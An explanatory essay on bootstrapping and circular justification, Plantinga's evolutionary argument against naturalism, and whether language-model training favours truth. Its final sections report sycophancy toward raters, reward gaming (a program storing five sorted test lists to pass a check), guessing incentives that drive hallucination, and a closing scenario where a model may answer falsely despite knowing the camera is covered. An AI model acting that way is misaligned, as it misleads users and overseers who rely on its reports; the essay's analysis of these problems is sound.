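Vogel proposed a ban on rule-circularity, under which nobody can justify a belief that a rule is reliable by applying that rule. Cohen objects that the ban rules out more than Vogel intended. Vogel meant to block only the final step, from a perfect record to reliability. But the colour beliefs that make up the record also come from the rule, and they support the conclusion that the rule is reliable. The ban would therefore stop the person from concluding even that the first card is red, which is the kind of belief Vogel meant to allow.

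Weisberg's *No Feedback* rule is more precise. Suppose someone infers an intermediate claim from some premises, and then a conclusion from that claim. If the premises don't support the conclusion by themselves, the rule blocks the second inference. Roxanne's premises are a list of needle positions. These don't suggest by themselves that the gauge is reliable, so she can't conclude that it is by first inferring fuel levels from them.

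*No Feedback* seems to describe what Roxanne did wrong, but Cohen thinks it also blocks reasoning that is plainly valid. The fact that a card looks red doesn't support the claim that its apparent colour matches its real colour. The rule therefore forbids that conclusion, even though it follows immediately from "the card looks red and is red", which the rule allows. Someone could then know that the card looks red and is red, but couldn't know that it is the colour it looks. This violates closure, the principle that people can extend their knowledge by deducing things from what they know. Weisberg considers applying the rule only to inductive reasoning, but then it wouldn't block the reasoning of Titelbaum's version of Roxanne, who needs only one reading and a deduction.

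In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) object that Weisberg's blanket rejection of this kind of reasoning is unwarranted. They think some fairly modest restrictions, drawn from an older discussion in the philosophy of science, are enough to deal with Roxanne's case. One contributor to that discussion, Clark Glymour, argued that scientists can use a hypothesis to calculate a quantity and then use the quantity to test the same hypothesis. For example, a student who assumes that current is proportional to voltage finds that 10 volts drive 2 amps through a wire, calculates a resistance of 5 ohms, and predicts 4 amps at 20 volts. Although she used the law to make the prediction, a reading of 3 amps would count against it, whereas no step in Roxanne's procedure could produce a result that counts against her gauge.

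Another diagnosis uses Nozick's sensitivity condition, which says that you know something only if you wouldn't believe it if it were false. If the gauge weren't reliable, Roxanne would still have gone through the same steps and believed that it was, so she doesn't know that it is. This explains the crystal ball too, but it depends on what the gauge would be like if it weren't reliable. Alvin Goldman suggests that the relevant alternative to reliable vision is *randomly* unreliable vision, which would produce so many inconsistencies that people would notice. If he is right, the belief that vision is reliable may be sensitive, though it isn't if the alternative is a consistent distortion.

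Sensitivity also seems to rule out too much. Someone who left a small candle burning in an empty room this morning knows tonight that it has burned down. But if a draught had blown it out at nine, she would still believe it had burned down. In *Truth-tracking and the Problem of Reflective Knowledge*, Salerno considers Vogel's own case against theories that rely on such conditions to be strong. Sensitivity also conflicts with closure. Roxanne may know that the needle points to "full" and that the tank is full, because she would have noticed if either were different. But she can't know that they match, because she would have believed they matched even if they didn't.

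Titelbaum locates the fault in what he calls a no-lose investigation. In his definition, a person is about to investigate a claim, and three things are true beforehand:

- The claim isn't yet justified for her.
- She knows that the investigation won't justify her in thinking the claim false.
- She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify it.

Titelbaum's example is a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to make up convincing ones if he doesn't. The jester is a ladies' man, and spends the evening telling true stories. If hearing them justified the king in believing the rumour, he could have obtained justification just by ordering favourable evidence. Titelbaum thinks a correct theory of justification can't allow this.

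Probability theory supports the idea. Before an investigation, a person's probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities she might have afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. If she starts at 50% and no result could take her below 50%, no result can take her above it either.

Vogel had already considered a similar suggestion and offered a counterexample. The process by which someone knows that she is conscious could never lead her to conclude that she isn't, yet it seems like a good process. Titelbaum answers that she always has justification for believing that she is conscious, so the case doesn't meet his first condition. It is more awkward for him that his definition concerns what a person knows in advance. An informed Roxanne who plans her readings is running a no-lose investigation, but a Roxanne who has never thought about it isn't, even though her reasoning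 is just as bad. Titelbaum can still use the definition to show that a theory is wrong if it allows the informed Roxanne's reasoning, and he admits that bootstrapping may have other faults.

Roger White has asked whether people should treat their own faculties as they would treat a thermometer, as a more or less reliable indicator of the facts. If the person with the coloured cards did this, "it looks red" would be a reading. His confidence that the card was red should then depend on how reliable he already took his eyes to be, just as Roxanne should be only 72.5% confident in her gauge. He would never get the run of successes, each of them certain, that he needs for his induction. He would also need some opinion about his eyes before he used them, and it isn't clear where he could get it. White also argues, as Cohen reports, that nobody could reasonably accept the perfect record and then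 refuse to conclude that the source is reliable. Coincidence is a poor explanation for a long run of correct judgements. If White is right, the mistake must come before the induction.

Peter Markie and Pryor think there may be no mistake in the reasoning. They see the problem with such arguments as their inability to persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion. This fits Alston's sceptic. Similarly, a person who doubts her own eyes loses her justification for the premises. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody in Roxanne's story doubts the gauge. Roxanne doesn't know whether it is reliable, and she still doesn't seem to know after looking at it for a month.

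Melchior argues that every available answer has a serious drawback. Anyone who holds that a source can give knowledge before its reliability is known must either accept easy knowledge or give up closure, and anyone who denies that it can ends up with scepticism. Scepticism seems fairly harmless for a fuel gauge, because Roxanne can get a dipstick, but it is much less attractive for perception as a whole.

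### Language models that grade themselves

A language model can produce both an answer and a verdict on that answer, so Roxanne's procedure is easy to repeat on a large scale. The value of the verdicts depends on how often the model marks its right answers as correct and how often it marks its wrong answers as correct.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. When it grades its answers, it approves 96% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. It therefore approves 672 + 210 = 882 answers and estimates its accuracy at 88%, although the true figure is 70%. Its approval is slightly informative, since 76% of the approved answers are right, compared with 70% of all answers. But calculating that 76% requires an answer key or some other check that doesn't rely on the model.

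Measuring self-preference also requires an outside standard. If a model rates its own answers higher than another model's, its answers may be better. A fair test would compare answers that an independent check has found equally good. Suppose the model approves 70% of its own wrong answers but only 45% of another model's equally bad ones. The 25-percentage-point difference then measures self-preference.

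Another common method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answers can differ. This resembles taking repeated readings from the gauge, except that an open question has many possible wrong answers. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree, but two wrong answers to an open question may not, so low agreement can reveal guessing. For example, suppose a question has four possible answers and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. If a model is wrong 95% of the time, two of its answers would agree only about 30% of the time, compared with about 90% for a model that is right 95% of the time.

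Comparing a model's answers with each other can't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the training text repeats a popular misconception, the model may give the same wrong answer in all twenty attempts at a question. Suppose the model gives stable answers to 800 questions in one set, and 700 of those answers are right, or 87.5%. In a second set, full of popular misconceptions, it might also give 800 stable answers but get only 350 of them right. The amount of agreement is the same in both sets, so someone who saw only the model's answers couldn't tell which set they came from.

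## Whether natural selection makes brains reliable

Someone who can't test a fuel gauge may still trust it because she knows how it was made. Many people trust brains for a similar reason, because natural selection produced them. Animals that often misjudged dangers such as cliffs left few descendants, so the brains that remain should get most such things right. But in an 1881 letter, Charles Darwin described a "horrid doubt" about whether human convictions are worth anything, given that the human mind developed from the minds of lower animals. He asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind.

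### Plantinga's argument

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, turns Darwin's doubt into an argument against naturalism, which he defines as the belief that there is no such person as God or anything like God. He has no quarrel with the claim that humans evolved. His target is the combination of naturalism (N) with evolution (E). If R is the claim that human cognitive faculties are reliable, the argument runs:

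1. The probability of R given N and E is either low or "inscrutable", meaning that nobody can estimate it.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has a defeater for R.
3. A defeater for R is also a defeater for every belief that her faculties produce, which is all of them.
4. N and E are among those beliefs, so she can't rationally accept them together.

The first step rests on the idea that selection acts on behaviour. An animal leaves descendants because of what it does, and its beliefs matter only if they affect what it does. Plantinga imagines creatures much like us on another planet and lists four ways in which their beliefs and behaviour could be related:

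- Their beliefs don't cause their behaviour at all. This is epiphenomenalism.
- Their beliefs cause their behaviour, but not because of what the beliefs mean. This is semantic epiphenomenalism, or epiphenomenalism about content.
- Their beliefs cause behaviour because of what they mean, and the creatures would be better off without them.
- Their beliefs cause behaviour because of what they mean, and this helps the creatures survive.

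Epiphenomenalism about content, the view that a belief's meaning has no effect on behaviour, is less strange than it sounds. A vending machine accepts a coin because of its weight and width, and the fact that the coin is legal tender plays no part. Similarly, if a belief is a structure of neurons, its connections and firing rates make the muscles contract, and Plantinga finds it very hard to see how its meaning could also affect behaviour. He therefore thinks that naturalists, who are nearly all materialists, probably have to accept epiphenomenalism. On this view, a belief's truth has no effect on behaviour either, so selection can't favour true beliefs over false ones.

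Even if meaning does affect behaviour, Plantinga thinks false beliefs could keep an animal alive as well as true ones. His example is Paul, a prehistoric hominid who meets a hungry tiger and needs to run. Paul might run because he wants to live and believes the tiger is dangerous. But he might instead want to be eaten, doubt that this tiger will eat him, and run off to look for a better one. Or he might think the tiger is a friendly cat, want to pet it, and believe that running away is the best way to do so.

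It is harder to see how nearly all of Paul's beliefs could be false while he still behaves sensibly. Plantinga suggests that the errors might be systematic. If Paul thinks that every plant and animal is a witch, his belief "that witch has ripe fruit" is false, but it still leads him to food.

To estimate the probability of R, Plantinga sets aside harmful beliefs as very unlikely. He gives a probability of 0.7 to the view that content has no effect on behaviour and 0.3 to the view that it has one. He then puts the chance of reliable faculties at 0.2 if content has no effect and at 0.9 if it has:

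> 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

He admits that these estimates are very vague, but says that they can change a good deal without much effect on the result. But under one of his own alternatives, in which the two views about content are equally likely, the total is 0.55, so the creatures' faculties are more likely to be reliable than not.

### A thousand beliefs at one half each

Plantinga also says that if a belief's truth makes no difference to whether it helps a creature survive, the chance that it is true is about one half. If the creature has 1,000 independent beliefs of this kind, and its faculties count as reliable only if at least three quarters of them are true, he puts the chance that its faculties are reliable below 10⁻⁵⁸.

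His arithmetic is right. The calculation is the same as for getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin:

> Σ C(1000, *k*) / 2¹⁰⁰⁰, for *k* from 750 to 1000, ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹

The expected number of heads is 500 and the standard deviation is about 16, so 750 is nearly sixteen standard deviations above the expected number. But the result depends almost entirely on the probability given to each belief.

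| Chance that each belief is true | Chance that at least 750 of 1,000 are true |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 0.7 | 0.00026 |
| 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.99995 |

If each belief has a 0.8 probability of being true, a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs is almost certain to be reliable by Plantinga's standard. With that many beliefs, the share that are true will almost certainly be close to the probability assigned to each one. So if Plantinga starts with a probability of one half, he has already assumed a creature that gets about half of its beliefs right.

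The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose someone knows only that a creature's faculties get either 90% or 10% of things right, and thinks the two equally likely. For her, the chance that any one of its beliefs is true is one half, as Plantinga says. But the chance that at least 750 of them are true is also about one half, because the same faculties produced them all, so they will mostly be right or wrong together.

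Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, asks what it would mean for a belief to have only an even chance of being true. Suppose there are predators behind half of the bushes, and an animal comes to believe that one is behind this bush. If the chance of a predator is still one half after the animal has formed the belief, the animal must be equally likely to form it whether or not a predator is there, so its beliefs about predators don't track predators at all. Marques Segundo concludes that Plantinga assumes the unreliability he is trying to prove.

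This is a little harsh, because Plantinga does argue for the figure of one half, on the grounds that truth makes no difference to survival. But one half doesn't follow even from that. An animal that guessed at random how many lions were behind a rock would be right much less than half the time. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, reject a similar inference elsewhere in his work. They say nobody has found a consistent version of the principle needed to derive definite probabilities from ignorance.

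### Which false beliefs were available

Fitelson and Sober don't deny that false beliefs could have saved Paul from the tiger, but they object that selection acts only on variants that actually turn up in a population. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them because no zebra ever had a machine gun, though one would have been at least as adaptive as running. To show that useful false beliefs were as likely to evolve as useful true ones, Plantinga would need a reason to think that our ancestors included people like Paul, and he doesn't give one.

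Paul's beliefs would also have to work in other situations. If he wants to be eaten and runs only because he thinks this tiger is unlikely to eat him, he is in great danger from the next tiger he thinks will. If he thinks the way to pet an animal is to run away from it, he will run from every harmless animal he wants to pet. A false belief can produce the right behaviour in one situation, but most people use the same belief in many situations, with different desires, and there it will usually produce the wrong behaviour.

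Paul's belief in witches doesn't have this weakness, because he treats witches exactly as other people treat plants and animals. But this also means he isn't wrong about very much. When he believes that the witch by the river has ripe fruit, Plantinga counts the whole belief as false, even though Paul is right about where the fruit is and that it is ripe. It helps here to divide R into separate claims about separate subjects, as Fitelson and Sober do, because a single percentage for all Paul's beliefs would hide the fact that he is highly reliable about where food is but very unreliable about what trees are.

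They also question whether the truth of beliefs would be unrelated to behaviour if beliefs didn't cause behaviour. In some human populations, resistance to malaria is correlated with anaemia, although neither causes the other, because the same gene causes both. If the same neural events cause an animal's beliefs and its movements, its beliefs might be true when its movements are useful. Similarly, the vending machine doesn't respond to whether a coin is legal tender, but nearly all the coins it accepts are, because the mint makes legal coins to the weight and width the machine checks.

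### Law's thirsty walker

Law, in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, explains how truth and useful behaviour could go together even if content had no effects. He suggests that what a belief means isn't wholly independent of what it makes people do. He pictures a points system in which several properties, some of them concerning behaviour, add to or subtract from a brain state's score. The state has a certain content if its score is high enough.

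Suppose a man is very thirsty, and the only water he can reach is five miles south. A state of his brain, combined with his desire for water, makes him walk five miles south. This counts strongly towards the state meaning *there is water five miles south*, and hardly at all towards its meaning *there is water five miles north* or *Paris is the capital of Bolivia*. So the state that saves him is probably a true belief. A state that sent him north would probably mean that there was water to the north, which is false, and he would die of thirst. Selection therefore favours true beliefs, whether the state moves his legs because of its meaning or only because of its wiring.

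Law says that many people find such links obvious, including people who don't think that behaviour settles everything about meaning, but he doesn't claim to have proved that the links exist. His example also takes the man's desire for granted, whereas Paul's story depends on odd combinations of belief and desire. If a man walks south, he could believe there is water there and want it, or he could believe that the south is dry and want to die. His behaviour leaves fewer alternatives as he eats, sleeps, avoids snakes and walks towards other ponds, because one reading of his brain states has to fit everything he does.

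Plantinga had already answered critics who said that true beliefs best explain an animal's success. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Naturalism Defeated?*, the 2002 collection of essays on his argument, quotes several of these answers. He says that every attempt to explain how content could affect behaviour has failed, and that only "magical thinking" could lead anyone to suppose that brain states must acquire true contents. In *Evolution versus Naturalism* he allows, for the sake of argument, that having a certain content might just be having certain neural properties. Content would then affect behaviour, but he thinks the neural properties would be just as adaptive if the content were false.

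For most everyday beliefs this seems to be a mistake. Suppose a state of Paul's brain means *there is a tiger here* and makes him run. It moves his legs in the same way whether or not a tiger is there, but running saves his life if there is one and wastes energy otherwise. So whether running is adaptive depends on whether a tiger is there, which is also what makes the belief true or false.

Plantinga can still ask why the state means *there is a tiger here* and not something quite different. Law's links are one answer. Millikan's account of meaning is another, and the reviewer complains that neither Plantinga nor his critics in the collection consider it. But her account doesn't require most beliefs to be true, as the monkeys' alarm calls show.

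### Fitness beats truth

Marques Segundo thinks biologists would want something more definite than Plantinga's stories about Paul. A football club with an excellent defence might do well with a poor goalkeeper, but no club would hire him just because that was possible. It would have to compare the costs and benefits of the candidates. Similarly, Plantinga would need a model that listed the kinds of brain available, the resources each used and how well each served its owner.

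The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues have built models of this sort, and they think that accurate perception loses. Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, imagine an animal that must choose between territories. The world can be in various states, each with a certain value to the animal, which they call its fitness. The animal doesn't see these states directly. It receives one of a limited number of percepts, and several states of the world can produce the same percept. They compare two strategies:

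- *Truth* works out which state of the world most probably produced each percept, and picks the territory whose most probable state has the highest fitness.
- *Fitness-only* gives each percept the average fitness of all the states that could have produced it, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the territory with the highest average.

Suppose one territory looks green and another looks red. The green one has a 60% chance of being in a state worth 5 and a 40% chance of being in a state worth 0, which averages 3. The red one has a 60% chance of being in a state worth 4 and a 40% chance of being in a state worth 10, which averages 6.4. An organism using the Truth strategy considers only the most likely state of each territory, so it compares 5 with 4 and chooses green. An organism using the Fitness-only strategy compares the averages and chooses red.

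The theorem says how often this sort of advantage is decisive. If the animal has |*X*| possible percepts, then over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

> (|*X*| − 3) / (|*X*| − 1)

This is only a third with 4 percepts, but about 78% with 10 and about 98% with 100. When one strategy dominates another in such a model, its share of the population grows until the other dies out.

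The theorem is less damaging to perception than its name suggests, because Truth is a rather odd strategy. An animal using it knows that green leaves a 40% chance of a worthless territory, but acts as if that chance were zero. An animal that used both probabilities to work out the average fitness would make the same choices as one using Fitness-only, and would have a more accurate view of the world than one using Truth. So the theorem shows that it is a bad idea to treat one's best guess as certain, which is a familiar result in decision theory, but it doesn't show that animals do better with inaccurate probabilities.

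Another problem is that averaging over all possible fitness functions repeats Plantinga's mistake of counting what is conceivable instead of what our ancestors faced. Most conceivable functions are erratic in a way that real animals rarely encounter. For example, 50 litres of water could be excellent, 51 fatal and 52 excellent again.

*Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) makes a better case against accuracy, using earlier simulations. Simulated animals competed for territories containing different amounts of resources. Some saw the amounts accurately, while others sorted the territories into a few crude categories by usefulness. When detailed information took enough time or energy to gather, the crude perceivers could drive the accurate ones to extinction. They also did well when a middling amount was best, as with water, since too little and too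 much can both kill. An animal may then need to see only whether a pond is good or bad, not whether a bad pond has too little water or too much.

Manolo Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argues that such results hold only for animals in which one cue leads to one response. Usefulness often depends on several pieces of information that arrive separately and mean little alone. Suppose a certain fruit is edible if it is red in spring or green in autumn, and poisonous otherwise. An animal can't tell whether to eat it from the colour alone or the season alone. It has to register both facts, which have nothing to do with its own interests, before it can work out whether the fruit is safe to eat.

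In *Flexible Goals Require That Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the variety of goals that perception serves. A person may want a stick for the fire in the morning and for self-defence at night, but the stick looks the same both times. In their evolutionary simulations, each perceptual system had to serve several goals without changing when the goal changed, and the number of independent goals varied. As that number grew, the difference between the fittest systems and the accurate ones disappeared.

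The pond example shows why. Someone who wants to drink may only need to distinguish middling water levels from all others. Someone who also wants to wade across needs to pick out low levels, and someone who wants to float a log needs to pick out high ones. If one way of seeing has to serve all three purposes, it must separate low, middling and high water. Each further purpose adds a distinction, and after enough of them the pond's appearance varies with the amount of water in it. This argument gives no reason to expect accuracy about features that never mattered to anything our ancestors did.

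### From a low probability to a defeater

Even if Plantinga is right that the probability of R given N and E is low, he still has to show that a naturalist should stop trusting her faculties. He argues for this by analogy. If you learned that the owner of a thermometer factory hated technology and made at least some of his thermometers unreliable, you wouldn't trust the one outside your window, even if you didn't know how many were bad. If you landed on a distant planet and found a radio that uttered English sentences about the weather in Beijing, you shouldn't believe them without knowing who made the radio or why.

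Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, replies that a low probability usually does not defeat a belief. Any particular poker hand is very improbable given almost everything else a player knows, but she can still see which cards she is holding. In his closest comparison, the owner of a telephone that has worked for years learns that almost all of the company's phones are unreliable. Merricks thinks she should conclude that she was lucky with hers. Fitelson and Sober likewise argue that all the evidence must be considered. A naturalist may have reasons to believe R that have nothing to do with evolution, and Plantinga never shows that she has none. They add that even a defeater for the claim that 90% of our beliefs are true would not defeat the claim that half of them are.

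Plantinga replies to Merricks that a faculty's origin has a special relevance that the probability of a poker hand lacks. Trusting a faculty, he says, requires that it be aimed at truth, and undirected evolution would aim it at survival, if at anything. This explains why origins are relevant, but not why they should outweigh everything else. A more serious difficulty for Merricks is that the telephone's owner has a record of successful calls, while nobody has an independent record for her faculties as a whole. Merricks therefore needs people to be entitled to trust their faculties before investigating them. Plantinga agrees that people begin with this entitlement, but thinks a naturalist loses it because of her view of her origins.

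Plantinga says that she couldn't recover her belief in R by studying evolution, because any argument she gave for it would be epistemically circular. She learned about the fossils, the DNA comparisons and the theory that connects them through eyes and brains. Biologists could still have found that the senses were less reliable, so their findings have some value for a person who already trusts the senses. But a brain with a consistent distortion could also produce a biology in which its own perceptions were accurate.

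Plantinga also has to use his brain to make his argument. He can fairly reply that he is only borrowing the naturalist's premises to show that they create a problem for naturalism. But Fitelson and Sober point out that a believer in God can't answer a doubt about all his faculties either, since he would have to use them to conclude that God had made them well. Plantinga doesn't need to prove that his faculties are reliable, as long as he has no special reason to doubt them. A naturalist can claim the same if he rejects Plantinga's view that evolved faculties would probably be unreliable if naturalism were true, so the disagreement depends on whether selection would favour true beliefs.

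Hoffman's attack would also undermine some of its own evidence if it succeeded. He holds that perception is like a computer desktop, whose icons are useful but look nothing like what goes on in the machine. The mathematics of his theorem doesn't depend on eyesight, but biologists had to look at bones, birds and bacteria to learn that human perception evolved. Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract principle of variation and selection, not the reality of bones. But that principle alone doesn't show that it applies to human beings. A defence of perception that succeeds can keep its evidence, although it is still circular.

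### Which beliefs selection supports

If we grant that biology is roughly right, the beliefs that natural selection supports best are those about where things are, how big they are, what is edible and which way another animal is moving. Mistakes about these are harmful, often immediately, and people use the same perceptions for many different purposes.

Beliefs about danger are a partial exception. Suppose an animal hears 100 rustles in the grass, and 5 of them are lions. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and the animal loses 100 units if it fails to run from a lion. An animal that believes "lion" at every rustle and runs loses 100 units in total, while one that never runs loses 500. The first animal does better, although 95% of its beliefs are false. In Fitelson and Sober's terms, its sensitivity, the chance that it believes there is a lion if there is one, is 100%. Its reliability, the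 chance that there is a lion if it believes there is one, is only 5%. The animal could behave just as well by believing "perhaps a lion", so selection for running doesn't determine which belief it will have.

Selection gives much less support to beliefs about philosophy, religion and theoretical science, because misunderstanding the nature of matter, for example, rarely caused anyone to die young. Plantinga notes that when Darwin wrote of his doubt, he was probably thinking of religious and philosophical convictions, not of beliefs such as that the teapot is in the cupboard. But Fitelson and Sober warn against assuming that reasoning which evolved for everyday problems must fail elsewhere. A rule such as "if *p* then *q*; *p*; therefore *q*" may help people reason about both tigers and quantum physics. The theory of evolution is one of these theoretical beliefs, so selection gives little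 direct reason to trust the brains that thought of it. The theory's support has to come from fossils, breeding experiments and DNA.

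## Whether training makes a model's outputs true

Natural selection favours true beliefs only where they help an animal leave descendants. Training a language model favours whatever outputs earn a better score, so its effect on truth depends on what the score measures. Developers usually train a model first to predict text, which is called pretraining. In post-training, they adjust it further, partly to suit the preferences of human raters and partly to pass automatic checks.

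### Predicting text

During pretraining, the model is given part of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that came next. If the passage is "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.11, while one that gave it 0.1 gets about 2.3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

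Training a model to predict text rewards truth when people mostly write the truth, as they do about capital cities. But if 70 of every 100 people who write about how much of the brain we use claim that it is only a tenth, the model gets its lowest average penalty by giving that claim a probability of 70%. This probability is well calibrated as a prediction of what the next writer will claim, but the claim is false.

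*Innovation* (2026) explains that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in an earlier mathematical treatment of the subject, defined a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it generates a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

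Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model which predicts its training text well will still generate falsehoods, even if all of that text is true. For example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their argument connects generating statements with judging them. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. To turn the model into a judge, they count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. They test this judge on a mixture in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random members of *E*. If err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, and err_judge is the share of the test that the judge gets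 wrong, then

> err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the training text and how often the model generates them.

For example, suppose the text consists of the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally common. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A model has learned 600 of the birthdays, and for each of the other 400 people it spreads its probability evenly over the year. Each date for these people gets a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects their 400 true birthdays along with the false ones. The judge gets 40% of the valid half of the test wrong and none of the other half, or 20% overall. Here δ is zero, so the model's error rate must be at least 0.40 − 0.003, or about 39.7%. The actual rate is 39.9%.

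The inequality holds because each kind of mistake by the judge requires the model to generate falsehoods. If the judge accepts a tenth of the statements in *E*, each accepted statement has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates one of them more than a tenth of the time. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up 40% of the text, a model with a small δ must also give about 40% of its probability to statements below the threshold. There are too few valid statements to account for much of that probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

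The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" for the 400 people. But if the training text never contains that answer, δ rises to 0.4 and the model predicts the text much worse. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is above zero, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would reduce the average penalty.

Kalai and colleagues use the facts that appear only once in training to estimate how many birthdays a model will not have learned. Their method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays a million times, and 200,000 people's birthdays are mentioned only once. Then the chance that the next mention will be of someone new is about 20%. The model may have memorised all 200,000 of those birthdays, but their number still indicates how much it hasn't seen.

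If sr is the share of mentions that are the only one of their kind, and *N* is the number of mentions, then with at least 99% probability

> err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With a share of 20%, a million mentions and no miscalibration, the guaranteed error rate is only 7.7%. With 100 million mentions, it is 18%. Both figures assume that birthdays follow no pattern and that people ask about individuals in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. A model asked mainly about Einstein will do much better.

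Models can make errors even when they aren't missing any facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a table of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and say "I don't know" to the rest. It would never make anything up, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

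### Pleasing raters and passing checks

In training on human preferences, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones raters prefer. This favours truth if the raters know the subject or look things up. Post-training has reduced some errors that models learn from their training text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But suppose raters compare a correct, cautious answer with a fluent false one, notice the mistake 40% of the time, and otherwise choose the fluent answer. The false answer wins 60% of the comparisons, so training makes the model more likely to give it.

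Raters may also like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five leading assistants they tested. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%. They also found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched their views. This suggests that raters' preferences contribute to sycophancy.

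Post-training can also worsen a model's calibration. OpenAI measured this for GPT-4 in 2023 on multiple-choice questions, in charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint. The average gap between the probability the model gave to answers and the share of those answers that were right was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after reinforcement learning on human preferences. The probabilities were those for the letters A to D, which a user wouldn't normally see. GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of the change may not carry over to current ones.

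Flattery doesn't affect the result of an automatic check. A developer can run a model's program on test cases, or compare its answer to a mathematics problem with a stored solution. If the stored solution is right, the model gets the reward only for the true answer, though it might have reached that answer by bad reasoning. Tests of programs are less complete. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the check uses five lists. The model gets the same reward for a program that sorts any list as for one that just stores the five sorted lists, although the claim "this program sorts lists" is true only of the first.

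### No marks for "I don't know"

Most checks, in training and in published tests, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. Giving that answer scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses will give about 70 false answers and finish about 30 points ahead of one that always responds "I don't know".

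Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose instead that tests deduct points for errors and announce the deduction in the question. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *t*. For the question answered at 30% confidence, the results are:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Expected score for answering | Score for "I don't know" |
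|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.3 − 6.3 = −6.0 | 0 |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model is more accurate by two percentage points. But if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

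Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. At the 3-point penalty, this means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

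The researchers also had each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared about the usual score would have had a reason not to use it. The method improved every model's score under the scoring with announced penalties. The researchers didn't train any models with the new scoring, so it is still unclear how much that would help.

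Later models still guess a lot. The website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so it is higher than the share of all questions the model got wrong. GPT-5.5 got 57% of all the questions right, so it got about 37% wrong and declined to answer only about 6%.

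### When the checker can't see the answer

A model that never guessed might still give a false answer when it had worked out the true one. Suppose a model watches a warehouse through a camera and answers questions about the stock. A thief tapes a photograph of full shelves over the lens. The photograph trembles slightly, and the model's internal states register that something is covering the camera, but a person watching the screen notices nothing. The manager asks the model whether the camera can still see the shelves.

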